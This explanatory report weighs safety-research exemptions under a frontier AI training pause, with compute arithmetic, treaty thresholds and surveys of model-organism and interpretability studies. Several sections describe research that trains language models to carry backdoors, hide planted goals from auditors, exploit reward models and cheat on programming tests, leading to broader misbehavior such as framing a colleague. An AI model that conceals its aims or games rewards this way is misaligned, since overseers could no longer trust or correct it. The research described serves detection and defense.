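# Pre-authorizing alignment and interpretability research training during a frontier AI pause

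## What a training pause forbids and what a class authorization would allow

A training pause is a binding halt on training artificial intelligence (AI) models above a stated limit, which one government may impose or several may agree on. Its advocates want to keep developers from building systems that nobody yet knows how to control. But researchers who study how to control AI systems also train models, and some of those models are large enough to exceed the limit. A pause would then stop safety research, which aims to make AI systems understood, controllable or aligned with human intent, along with capability research, which aims to make systems that do more, or do the same at lower cost. A government that paused training could give standing permission to a class of safety training runs, license them one at a time, or exempt none of them.

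No binding pause of this kind was in force by December 2026, only voluntary delays. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced that Anthropic, the AI developer he heads, had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, while smaller internal research went on, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). A company can end its own delay whenever it likes. Amodei rejects an actual pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026), who writes for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, quotes this line and disagrees with it in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He wants AI research and development to stop as soon as possible to give governments time to negotiate an international deal.

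### How developers train a model, and what it costs in computation

A language model is a network of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, developers start with random parameters and have the network predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text, adjusting the parameters slightly after each batch. Most of what the model can do comes from this stage. Fine-tuning continues the process on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task repeatedly, a scoring rule or a second model grades the attempts, and developers adjust the parameters to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on an existing model are together called post-training.

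Most proposals for a pause measure training by the arithmetic it consumes. The unit is the FLOP, one operation on decimal numbers, and a rule of thumb gives the total for a language model:

C = 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. Making a prediction takes two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. The formula is rough. In reinforcement learning, for instance, the model also generates the text that the developers grade, at about two operations per parameter per token, and whoever writes a legal limit would have to specify whether those operations count.

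Suppose a university group wants to know whether a hidden goal that enters a model during pretraining is harder to find than one added later by fine-tuning. It plans to train a model with 4 billion parameters from scratch on 500 billion tokens. The run would take 6 × (4 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^11) = 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, which is tiny by the standards of commercial AI. Whether the group could go ahead during a pause depends on how the pause is worded.

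### The MIRI draft as a worked example

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). MIRI's researchers expect superhuman AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead the agreement and other states would join. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses that would need further study. No government has adopted the draft, but it is specific enough to test a research project against.

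The treaty would regulate new training runs by the amount of computation they use. Below 10^22 FLOP, the monitored threshold, anyone could train without approval. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need prior approval, be monitored, and use only methods on an approved list. Above 10^24 FLOP, the strict threshold, training would be illegal. Scher and colleagues set that ceiling slightly below the leading models of August 2025. DeepSeek-V3, an openly released Chinese model, for example, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. They would have preferred to set limits by what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they use computation as a proxy.

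The draft sets a separate limit for models that existed before the agreement. Any further training of these models counts as post-training and is prohibited above 10^23 FLOP. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and copies of many were already public. Governments cannot recall those copies, but Scher and colleagues reason that governments can stop anyone from changing them on a large scale.

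Safety research that fine-tunes existing models could mostly continue under this ceiling without an exemption. By the formula, 10^23 FLOP is enough to train an older 70-billion-parameter model on about 240 billion more tokens, and the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP is enough for about 24 billion. A fine-tuning experiment on 100 million tokens would use 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a two-hundredth of the monitoring threshold. The draft would restrict safety work that pretrains sizable models or runs very long reinforcement learning.

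A researcher who stays under all of these limits can still break the treaty, because a separate article restricts research by its content. It covers improvements to the training of general-purpose AI that would significantly raise capability or dramatically cut the computation needed, methods for spreading a training run over scattered sites, and better AI chips. An international technical body would sort such work into "controlled" research, which it monitors, and "prohibited" research, which nobody may do, fund, teach or publish. The article sets no minimum in FLOP, so a student who tested a much more efficient training algorithm on a toy network might be in breach even at a billionth of the monitored threshold.

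The pause restricts research as well as training runs because more efficient algorithms would soon let developers reach the prohibited capabilities within the FLOP limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year, and that the transformer architecture behind today's language models alone cut it by a factor of about seven. An exemption for safety research therefore has to specify which restriction it lifts. Permission to train above 10^22 FLOP would not help much if a group's method falls under the research ban, and lifting that ban for "safety" work would permit much more than allowing a few extra runs would.

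### How much depends on where the line lies

Other drafters would not restrict the university group. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight documents on how states might verify and enforce an AI agreement. Four of them specify thresholds for total training computation: the MIRI draft, *Building the Pause Button* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The other four focus on verification methods and do not specify a threshold.

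| Proposal | Approval, monitoring or license above | Prohibition above |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI draft) | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for post-training of older models |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | no figure | 10^25 FLOP |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| Aguirre | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |

The compute thresholds for prohibition differ by a factor of a thousand across the proposals, and so do the thresholds at which a researcher first needs permission. The hidden-goal experiment, at 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, needs approval from two governments under the MIRI draft. The lowest FLOP limit in each of the other three proposals is about 800 times higher than the experiment's compute. MIRI's *Summary* mentions an estimate that, as of 2025, about 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP, the first of them GPT-4. If the threshold were 10^25 FLOP, the only pretraining experiments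 that needed an exemption would be those that train a model on the scale of GPT-4, and few safety groups could pay for one.

Even the looser proposals use criteria other than FLOP totals. Miotti and colleagues would also require a license for any modification that increases an existing model's capability, regardless of how much computation it uses. A fine-tuning experiment could therefore need a license even if it falls below every FLOP limit in the table.

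Even a generous compute threshold would have to fall over time to keep the same capabilities out of reach. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), also from MIRI, estimates that the computation needed for a given capability shrinks by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A threshold lowered at the same pace from 10^25 FLOP would reach 10^22 in a little over six years at the slowest rate and in under two at the fastest. The decline would probably be slower in practice, because restrictions on research are meant to slow it. Still, legislators who decide that they need no safety exemption at 10^25 may find in a few years that they do, and would then have to write one under pressure.

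Some proposals restrict chips instead of counting FLOP, which changes the form a research exemption takes. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an opinion article of October 2026, three Berkeley professors describe a "hardwired pause". Governments would halt production of chips that can train models, allow chips that can only run approved models, and phase out the old stock. A safety researcher with every necessary permit might then have no chips to train on. The professors therefore propose internationally governed "scientific preserves", where training-capable chips would remain available for declared and transparent research. The exemption would then consist of access to these chips, and whoever runs a preserve would decide which research can use them.

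In *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (2026), do Rosario reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, would limit the outcome of training. Companies would commit not to go beyond a certain perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, until researchers can better understand and monitor what models do. Small experimental models predict text far worse than leading ones, so the limit would rarely affect them. Pachocki named no starting level and, according to UA.News, concedes that laboratories calculate perplexity differently. Without an agreed value for the limit, an exemption from it is hard to write.

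### Class authorization and individual license

A class authorization gives standing permission to every training run that meets published conditions, without a separate decision on each one. An individual license is permission that an authority grants for one named run or project after reviewing it. American sanctions law has long made the same distinction between general licenses, which let anyone carry out a described type of transaction without applying, and specific licenses, which are issued in response to individual applications.

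The approval procedure in the MIRI draft is close to a pure individual license, and the hidden-goal experiment shows what it would require of researchers. A serious version of that experiment needs several runs. Suppose the group trains the model three times with the hidden goal and three times without it, varying the random starting values, so that it can tell a real effect from chance. That makes six runs of 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP each. On 16 H100s, the Nvidia chip the draft uses as its reference, each run would take about nine days under Scher and colleagues' own optimistic assumptions about speed. MIRI describes a cluster of that size as typical of a well-funded university laboratory.

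Before a run begins, the group must hand over all its training code, give the technical body supervised access to all its data, and estimate the run's FLOP. An American and a Chinese inspector must both be at the facility and approve the run in writing. Either can refuse or demand changes, and the article on training sets no deadline for them. The group must report each run, so it repeats this process six times unless the inspectors agree to bundle the reports. During a run, the researchers may make only small changes from a list agreed beforehand. They must supply checkpoints (saved copies of the half-trained model) on request, and must stop if the technical body sees worrying behavior. The technical body can also ask for the finished model, and almost certainly will, because the group set out to produce worrying behavior.

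No comparable text exists for a class authorization, so the conditions here are invented. Suppose an authority publishes a rule that lets research groups train models with up to 5 × 10^22 FLOP per run on a registered cluster, provided that they file a notice three days ahead, keep complete logs for two years, and never let the trained model leave the cluster. The group reads the rule, concludes that its experiment qualifies, files one notice for all six runs and starts three days later. If the first results suggest that 500 billion tokens were too few, the group can double the number without asking, because each run would then take 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP and still meet the conditions. An auditor may read the logs after the experiment ends, and if the group was wrong to conclude that it qualified, it faces a penalty at that point.

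Under a license, an official decides before training starts and shares the blame for a bad decision. Under a class authorization, the researcher decides and the official checks later, when a dangerous model may already exist. An official who wrongly grants a license lets one project through, whereas a badly worded class condition lets through every project that fits its wording, including those of people who went looking for the gap. Licensing is slower, however. If each approval took a month, the six runs would spend six months in the queue for less than eight weeks of computation, and researchers would soon propose fewer repetitions or none, which would make the science worse.

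A class authorization could be revocable. The MIRI draft lets its technical body halt "a training run or class of training runs", and lets its director-general change the thresholds immediately, for up to thirty days, when delay would pose a security risk. An authority with these powers could suspend a class permission as quickly as a single license, though this would stop careful groups as well as the careless one that prompted the suspension.

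### Whether to continue, how to define, when to permit

Arguments about exemptions often conflate three questions that need separate answers: whether safety training should continue during a pause, whether anyone can define it well enough to write into a rule, and whether permission should come in advance.

Whether safety research should continue during a pause depends on its value and risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper that models rules for slowing an AI company down, represents both options as shares of computation. To illustrate the paper's rules with made-up figures, suppose a company uses 60 percent of its computation for customers, 30 percent for capability research and 10 percent for safety research. In one version of a pause, all computation goes to customers, and both kinds of research fall to zero. In the other, customers keep their 60 percent and the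 capability share goes to safety research, which rises to 40 percent. The regulator has to choose before knowing how productive the extra safety research will be.

A pause that includes more safety research requires a definition of safety research. To enforce it, a regulator must verify that dedicated capability research has stopped and that the computation labeled "safety" is used for safety research. Even someone who wants safety research to continue may doubt that this is possible, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully makes it both easier to control and a better product. The rule Amodei proposes for American law has the same problem. UA.News reports that it would bar a much stronger new model from helping to improve its successors for 60 to 90 days, with narrow exceptions for safety and compliance work. The exceptions would work only if companies and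 regulators could recognize such work.

The timing of approval is a separate question. A regulator might value safety training and feel able to define it, yet still insist on reviewing each project first, because one wrongly permitted run could do more harm than a hundred delayed ones. Rules can also authorize a class of runs in advance without defining safety research. The MIRI draft does this by allowing anyone to train a model below 10^22 FLOP without asking, for any purpose that the research ban leaves open, so no inspector has to decide whether a run counts as safety research.

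## Model organisms and replication studies: why they need training

The freedom to train small models without asking permission helps safety researchers only if their experiments are small. A pause would not affect researchers who only question a finished model, because they train nothing. Others train a flaw into a model so that they can study it. They call the result a model organism, after the animals that biologists study in place of humans. Still others repeat published experiments that involved training a model.

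### How researchers make a model organism

If a test for hidden goals finds nothing in a commercial chatbot, researchers cannot tell whether the chatbot has no hidden goal or the test does not work. To measure how good the test is, they need models whose flaws they already know, and the surest way to know about a flaw is to train it into the model. Instructing a model to behave badly would put the flaw in the instructions, so the model could not be used to test methods for finding or removing flaws in the parameters.

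An early example, Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), trained backdoors into language models, meaning bad behavior that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Standard safety training could fail to remove the backdoors, which persisted most in the largest models. Later projects have kept the same general procedure.

The work starts with an existing model, usually one whose parameters anyone can download. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built the 56 model organisms in *AuditBench* from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, Meta's open model with 70 billion parameters. They chose 14 behaviors to plant. Some, such as flattery, appear in many ordinary answers, while others, such as a secret loyalty to one country, appear only when the conversation turns to a related subject.

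Next, the researchers prepare material that will induce the flaw. This can be conversations in which an assistant displays the behavior or invented documents that describe the model as having it. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues used either 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations or 3,000 demonstration conversations mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones to keep the model normal on most inputs. Researchers can also use reinforcement learning with a scoring rule that rewards the wrong thing.

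Then they fine-tune the model on this material. Most groups freeze the original parameters and train a small set of additional ones, which saves memory and computation. One round of training is often not enough. Many of the AuditBench models readily described their hidden behavior when asked, which would have made the audit too easy, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models again, this time not to disclose it. With 14 behaviors, two kinds of material and two methods for the second round, they produced 56 models.

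Before anyone uses a model organism, its makers have to confirm that the flaw is there. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each model through 50 scenarios designed to bring out its planted behavior and had another language model grade the answers. All 56 models showed the behavior more strongly than the original Llama did. The makers should also check that the behavior stays away when its trigger is absent, and that training has not badly damaged the model in other ways. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) reviewed eleven earlier projects in *How to Train Your Model Organism*. All eleven had measured how often the target behavior occurred. By their count, none had fully measured whether the model could still hold an ordinary conversation, although Sheshadri and colleagues report some checks of whether their models could still follow instructions.

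The experiment begins only after all this. The researchers give the model to a person or program without revealing the flaw, then score the detection or repair method against the known answer.

### What researchers have learned from them

In AuditBench, the investigator was a program built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. It questioned each of the 56 models, wrote up to 25,000 tokens, and then named ten candidates for the hidden behavior. An audit counted as a success if any of the ten was right, which is a generous standard. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated each audit 16 times and compared 13 sets of tools.

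The investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of audits with only a chat window. The best tool raised this to 58.0 percent. It used a helper model to write many varied texts, had the suspect model continue them outside the usual chat format, and gave the investigator all the results. Tools that read or alter a model's internal activity did worse. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on models that had learned their behavior from documents and had received the milder training against disclosure. They made almost no difference on the corresponding models trained on conversations. One tool, meant to push a model toward honesty, cut success over the whole collection to 22.3 percent.

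Audit success depended heavily on how the researchers had made the model. The best tool succeeded in 86.6 percent of audits on the easiest group, but its advantage largely disappeared on models trained on conversations and then put through the stronger second round. If Sheshadri and colleagues had trained only one kind of organism, they would have reached a much more confident and probably wrong conclusion. This is a practical reason such projects train dozens of models.

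Other researchers use model organisms to find out how flaws arise. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with security holes, starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect also occurs with other kinds of bad examples, under reinforcement learning, and in models that never had safety training. Further fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless data can reverse it.

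The effect is real but uneven. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared three model organisms from the fields of medicine, finance and sports. Each model answered 168 questions from outside these fields, eight times per question. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8 percent of the time, the finance model 34.5 percent and the sports model 27.3 percent, so about two-thirds or more of each model's answers were still acceptable.

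In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of emergent misalignment in four open models. They identified patterns of internal activity that fine-tuning on bad data strengthens, including patterns related to deception and sarcasm. When they artificially strengthened individual patterns in an aligned model, up to 62 percent of its answers became misaligned. Adjusting the patterns in a misaligned model brought it nearly back to normal. They then searched a million web documents from an open pretraining collection for text that activates the same patterns, and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

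This suggests that the models learn the patterns behind misalignment in pretraining, and that fine-tuning only activates them. But the search shows which texts match the patterns, not that these texts created them. A direct test would be to pretrain one model with the villain stories and another without them, then fine-tune both on the same bad examples. That would take far more computation than anything Vetter and colleagues did.

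### Why repeating a study can mean training again

If researchers publish a model organism, another group can download it and run the same tests without training anything. This checks the measurements, but not whether the same training would produce the same flaw again or in a different model.

Some replication studies need training because the original models are not public. In late 2025, Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat on programming tasks during its commercial training went on to misbehave in other ways. Neither the parameters of its Claude models nor the details of that training are public. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, wanted to study how cheating leads to wider misbehavior, but could not tell whether the finding held for other models. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) therefore rebuilt the experiment with open models in *(Some)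 Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They used Olmo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, with 20 and 120 billion.

In one version, they trained each model on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing ways to cheat, then on ordinary instructions, and finally with reinforcement learning on programming problems whose tests it could pass by cheating. They ran the last stage twice per model with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the chance elements of a run. Both Olmo models learned to cheat, but both GPT-OSS models learned to only when the prompt also described the tricks.

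The wider misbehavior was much less consistent. On a combined misalignment score, the two runs of the 7-billion-parameter model reached 12.8 and 10.0 percent, and those of the 32-billion-parameter model 6.3 and 5.7 percent. Most of the increase came from a single test of whether the model will frame a colleague, which the smaller model did in 65 percent of cases in one run and 39 percent in the other. A control model that had the same reinforcement learning but no opportunity to cheat also became slightly more misaligned, so part of the smaller model's increase may be unrelated to cheating. For the larger model, the increase over the control was significant.

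Anthropic found that training on the documents alone did not make its model misaligned, but in Golechha and colleagues' replication, the larger Olmo and the larger GPT-OSS became noticeably more misaligned at this stage. The difference could come from the choice of model, the programming tasks, the documents or chance, and only more training runs could show which.

A second replication was closer to the original, though not identical. Anthropic had trained a model to exploit errors in the reward model, the program that grades answers during reinforcement learning, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then tried to uncover the model's objective. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt this model from Llama 3.3 70B so that outsiders could practice on it. They trained it on documents about 52 supposed quirks of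 reward models, such as favoring answers that recommend films, and then on pairs of better and worse answers. They left five of the quirks out of the second stage, and the finished model exploited those as well, so it had apparently learned a general aim of scoring well with the reward model rather than just a list of habits.

After a final stage of training in concealment, the replicated model revealed almost nothing about its quirks. Two extraction techniques that had revealed information about the quirks in 1.2 and 11.4 percent of samples from Anthropic's model essentially failed on the replica. Researchers would have overrated these techniques if they had seen only the original, and might have dismissed them if they had seen only the replica.

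Small choices in training can even reverse a result. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication of the backdoor experiment with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. Whether later training removed the backdoor depended on the model, on the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters), and on whether the training examples came from a model that had reasoned about its answers first. Anthropic had found that such examples made a backdoor harder to remove, but in the replication they seemed to make it easier. The researchers recommend many ablations, which here means retraining the model with one choice changed each time.

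Wang and colleagues show that a poorly made organism can distort the evaluation of a detection method. They took 80 published organisms based on a 2-billion-parameter model, each with a hidden rule for answering yes or no, and trained new versions with the same rules by a different method. The published organisms had kept 85.7 percent of the base model's conversation score but only 46.7 percent of its natural reasoning score. The new versions recovered much of the loss. One simple tool for reading a model's internal activity was better at recovering the hidden rule in models whose general abilities had improved more. The relationship is only moderate and comes from small models, but it means that a tool may look useless because the organism was damaged, and checking this requires training a better organism.

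Even with the same recipe, training results vary with the random starting parameters and the random order of the documents. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) measured the influence of both. The team used Pythia, a family of models that a group around the nonprofit EleutherAI built for research. They pretrained five of its smaller sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, nine more times each. Including the original runs, they had ten models per size that differed only by chance.

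Average accuracy was mostly stable, but individual answers were less so. Two models of the same size typically agreed on which answer to choose at about 0.5, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Two of the ten largest models were clear outliers, with sudden jumps in their error during training. A group that could afford only one run and happened to get one of these two would have published a misleading result without any way to notice.

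Finally, some claims are about the training process itself, so nobody can test them on a finished model. To test them, researchers need to know what data a model was trained on and when. For *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained a family of models on public data in a fixed order and saved 154 checkpoints of each. From the checkpoints alone, they found that after 65,000 steps, almost halfway through training, the models with at least 2.8 billion parameters began to do better on tasks whose terms occurred often in the training data.

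But they had to train models to show that data causes a behavior. They went back to earlier checkpoints and repeated the last 7 or 21 percent of the training with most pronouns changed to feminine ones. These models scored lower on a measure of gender bias. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) similarly varied the learning schedule during fine-tuning to see whether a model could master the narrow bad examples without becoming broadly misaligned. They found no good case of this.

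Saved checkpoints spare researchers a lot of pretraining. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) released thousands of them for models of 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, together with the data and code. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) did the same for that model's successor, so Golechha and colleagues could insert their documents after pretraining without doing the pretraining themselves. But a checkpoint only lets researchers change what comes after it, so they would have to restart training from the beginning to find out whether an early event happened by chance.

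### How much computation the work takes

One can estimate these studies' training compute with the formula from the previous section, 6 × parameters × tokens, and compare the result with the limits in the MIRI draft treaty.

A small fine-tune takes little compute. Golechha and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 150 million tokens of synthetic documents and 216 million tokens of instructions, which took 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (3.66 × 10^8) = 1.5 × 10^19 FLOP, not counting the reinforcement learning.

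Training a larger model still takes little compute. The synthetic documents of Golechha and colleagues averaged about 1,070 tokens. If the 40,000 documents behind an AuditBench model were about as long, they came to about 43 million tokens, and training a 70-billion-parameter model on them for one pass took about 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP. This estimate is probably too high, because the formula assumes that all parameters change, and Sheshadri and colleagues froze most of them.

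Pretraining takes far more compute. Biderman and colleagues trained every Pythia model on 300 billion tokens, so repeating the run for the largest, with 12 billion parameters, would take 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens in initial pretraining, 100 billion tokens of selected data in each of two parallel runs, and 100 billion tokens of long documents. The total is 5.8 trillion tokens, which required 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

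| Training | FLOP | Under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune of a 7-billion-parameter model on 366 million tokens | 1.5 × 10^19 | free, about 650 times below the monitored threshold |
| Fine-tune of a 70-billion-parameter model on 43 million tokens | 1.8 × 10^19 | free, about 550 times below the monitored threshold |
| Repeat of Pythia with 12 billion parameters | 2.2 × 10^22 | needs approval and monitoring |
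| Repeat of Olmo 3 with 32 billion parameters | 1.1 × 10^24 | prohibited, about 10 percent above the strict threshold |

Neither of the two fine-tunes needs an exemption from the FLOP limits, and both are so far below them that errors in the estimates hardly matter. Even if the second round of training doubled the computation for each AuditBench model, all 56 together would use only about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, a fifth of what the draft allows for a single run without approval. The thousands of audits that followed do not count toward the limit, because nobody trains the suspect model during an audit. All four cases in the table also fall below the limits in the other three proposals that set them, which start at 10^25 FLOP. Miotti and colleagues' license requirement for any change that makes a model more capable could still apply to Golechha and colleagues, who trained their models on instructions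 and programming problems before and while planting the flaw.

Researchers could also fine-tune much larger models. They could train a trillion-parameter model on about 1.7 billion tokens before reaching 10^22 FLOP, almost 40 times as many tokens as in the AuditBench estimate. They would reach the memory limit sooner. Scher and colleagues would allow undeclared chip clusters only up to the capacity of 16 H100s, including their 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and a trillion parameters at two bytes each take up 2,000 gigabytes. The researchers would therefore have to work in a declared and monitored facility, but they would still not need approval for the run.

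A fine-tuning study is most likely to exceed the free allowance if it uses reinforcement learning. If text generation counts toward the total, reinforcement learning takes eight operations per parameter per token, and a 32-billion-parameter model would reach the monitored threshold after about 39 billion tokens. Academic groups will rarely need that many, but a faithful replication of a commercial developer's reinforcement learning might.

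Whether a pretraining study needs approval depends on the model's size and the number of tokens it is trained on. The nine extra runs of the 410-million-parameter Pythia took about 7 × 10^20 FLOP each, so none would have needed approval. All 45 runs by van der Wal and colleagues total 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP, just over the monitored threshold. The draft applies its limits to individual runs, but its definition of a training run includes a "large-scale hyperparameter search", in which developers train many versions of a model to find the best settings. An inspector might treat 45 repetitions the same way. To avoid a dispute, an authority would have to say how it counts repetitions with different seeds.

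Partial retraining is easier to keep under the monitored threshold. Repeating the last 21 percent of training for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model would take about 4.5 × 10^21 FLOP, less than half the threshold. Experiments like the pronoun experiment could therefore go ahead during a pause even at this size, provided that someone had saved the right checkpoint.

Newer models take more computation to train than their size suggests, because developers now train small models on far more text. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) lists OLMo-1B as trained on 3.1 trillion tokens, ten times as many as any Pythia model. Repeating that training run would take about 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP and need approval, even though the model has only about a billion parameters. Repeating the run for OLMo-2-7B, which was trained on 3.9 trillion tokens, would take about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. A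 class authorization that listed permitted model sizes and ignored tokens would not reflect how much computation either run needs.

Cost will deter most groups from repeating the training of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, whether or not the law allows it. Ettinger and colleagues report that the training, including the stages after pretraining, took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 chips and would cost about $2.75 million at rental prices. A group that could afford this could stay under the strict threshold by stopping after 5.2 trillion tokens. It could then study most of the pretraining, but not the later stages on selected data and long documents.

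The draft could still permit the whole run through a carve-out. Scher and colleagues would let the technical body grant carve-outs for safety evaluations, medical technology and other activities that its director-general considers safe, unless the United States or China objects. A carve-out could allow supervised runs above the strict threshold, and between the two thresholds it could create a presumption of approval, which is close to a class authorization. The draft doesn't mention model organisms or replications. An exact repeat of a published model would be a good candidate for a carve-out, since the result is no more capable than what anyone can already download, and an inspector can check the code and data against the published originals. But most researchers will want to change something, such as the data in the villain-story experiment, and developers also change the data to make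 models more capable.

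## Interpretability research: when reading a network requires training one

Interpretability researchers study what a trained network computes internally. Much of this work uses models that already exist, so a pause on training would affect the field unevenly. Some researchers only run a finished model and analyze its internal activations, or compare checkpoints saved during training. Others train a small auxiliary network on those activations. A few pretrain a new language model with a structure that makes it easier to interpret.

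All of them work with activations, the numbers that each layer of a language model passes to the next as it processes a token. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, each layer passes on 2,304 numbers per token. Activations change with every input, whereas the parameters stay fixed once training ends. Anyone who has the model can record its activations, but it is hard to tell what they represent.

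### Reading a finished model

One of the strongest results of 2026 came almost entirely from a finished model. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which translates activations into words that the model is inclined to say. To build the lens for one layer, they ran the model on 1,000 prompts and calculated how a small change in that layer's activations would alter the activations in the final layer. Each calculation gives a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, and the lens is their average:

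J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the list of activations in layer ℓ at token t, and t′ is the same token or any later one. Averaging removes effects specific to one prompt and leaves the layer's general influence on the model's output. To read a list of activations, the researchers multiply it by J_ℓ, apply the model's own last step to score every token in the vocabulary, and take the highest-scoring tokens as the reading.

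Gurnee and colleagues tried the Jacobian lens on the model organism that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in reward models and hide this aim. On ordinary prompts, the words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the 25 highest-scoring tokens as the model began its answers. They never appeared in a baseline model without the hidden aim, and an older method, the logit lens, found neither word. The Jacobian lens can identify only concepts that fit into a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

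Building the lens uses backpropagation, the procedure that calculates how to correct parameters during training, but the researchers do not make the corrections. A rule that defines training as adjusting parameters would not cover this work, though an inspector who can see only the chips' activity might mistake it for training.

The lens also works on saved checkpoints. Gurnee and colleagues compared four from the experiment in which an Anthropic model learned to cheat on programming tasks. Words such as "fake" and "secretly" were almost absent from the baseline's readings but became common after fine-tuning on documents about cheating, before any reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning strengthened the signal, and later safety training weakened it. The comparison required no new training, but only because Anthropic had kept the checkpoints. A pause would leave old checkpoints usable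 but prevent most new ones from being made.

The researchers trained a model only in the paper's last experiment. They took 10,000 unfinished task transcripts, added a question asking the model to reflect on its principles, and fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 on suitable answers. They then tested how honestly it reported on work that contained a fabricated software bug. Its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, although nobody asked it to reflect during the test. When the researchers suppressed the lens directions for words about ethics and reflection, the score rose to 0.22. Anthropic does not publish the model's size, but even with 100 billion parameters and 10,000 tokens per transcript, the fine-tuning would have taken only about 6 × 10^19 FLOP.

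### How sparse autoencoders and transcoders work

A single activation in a network often responds to many unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a layer represents more concepts than it has activations, so each concept corresponds to a pattern across many activations, and the patterns overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to separate these patterns.

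Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained hundreds of them on Google's Gemma 2 models. They began by running a model on billions of tokens and storing its activations at one site, such as the output of layer 12. The autoencoder's first half, the encoder, turns each list of activations x into a much longer list:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

W_enc is a matrix and b_enc a list of constants, both learned. The function σ sets every entry below a learned threshold to zero. The entries of f(x) are called latents, and there are between about 16,000 and a million of them, nearly all zero for any given token. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original activations from the few that remain:

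x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Training adjusts the matrices, constants and thresholds to make this loss as small as possible:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. The second term is the sparsity penalty, the number of nonzero latents times a constant λ. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an autoencoder can rebuild an activation list with an error of 0.20 using 60 latents, or 0.15 using 100. If λ is 0.001, the losses are 0.26 and 0.25, so training favors 100 latents. If λ is 0.002, the losses are 0.32 and 0.35, so training favors 60. Nobody knows the right value in advance, so Lieberum and colleagues trained several versions for each site.

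The result is an unlabeled dictionary of directions, one for each latent. To label a latent, a researcher or another language model compares the texts that activate it and proposes a label based on what they appear to have in common. Researchers can then test the label by strengthening the latent's direction in the original model and checking whether the model's answers change accordingly.

A transcoder has the same two halves as an autoencoder, but it learns to produce the output of an MLP from the MLP's input, again with only a few active latents. An MLP is a component in each layer of a language model that processes one token at a time. A transcoder therefore approximates a step of the model's computation, whereas an autoencoder shows what the model represents at one point. The model's attention patterns determine which earlier tokens it draws on. When these patterns are held fixed, the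 direct connections between the latents of two transcoders are linear, so researchers can trace how one latent contributes to another.

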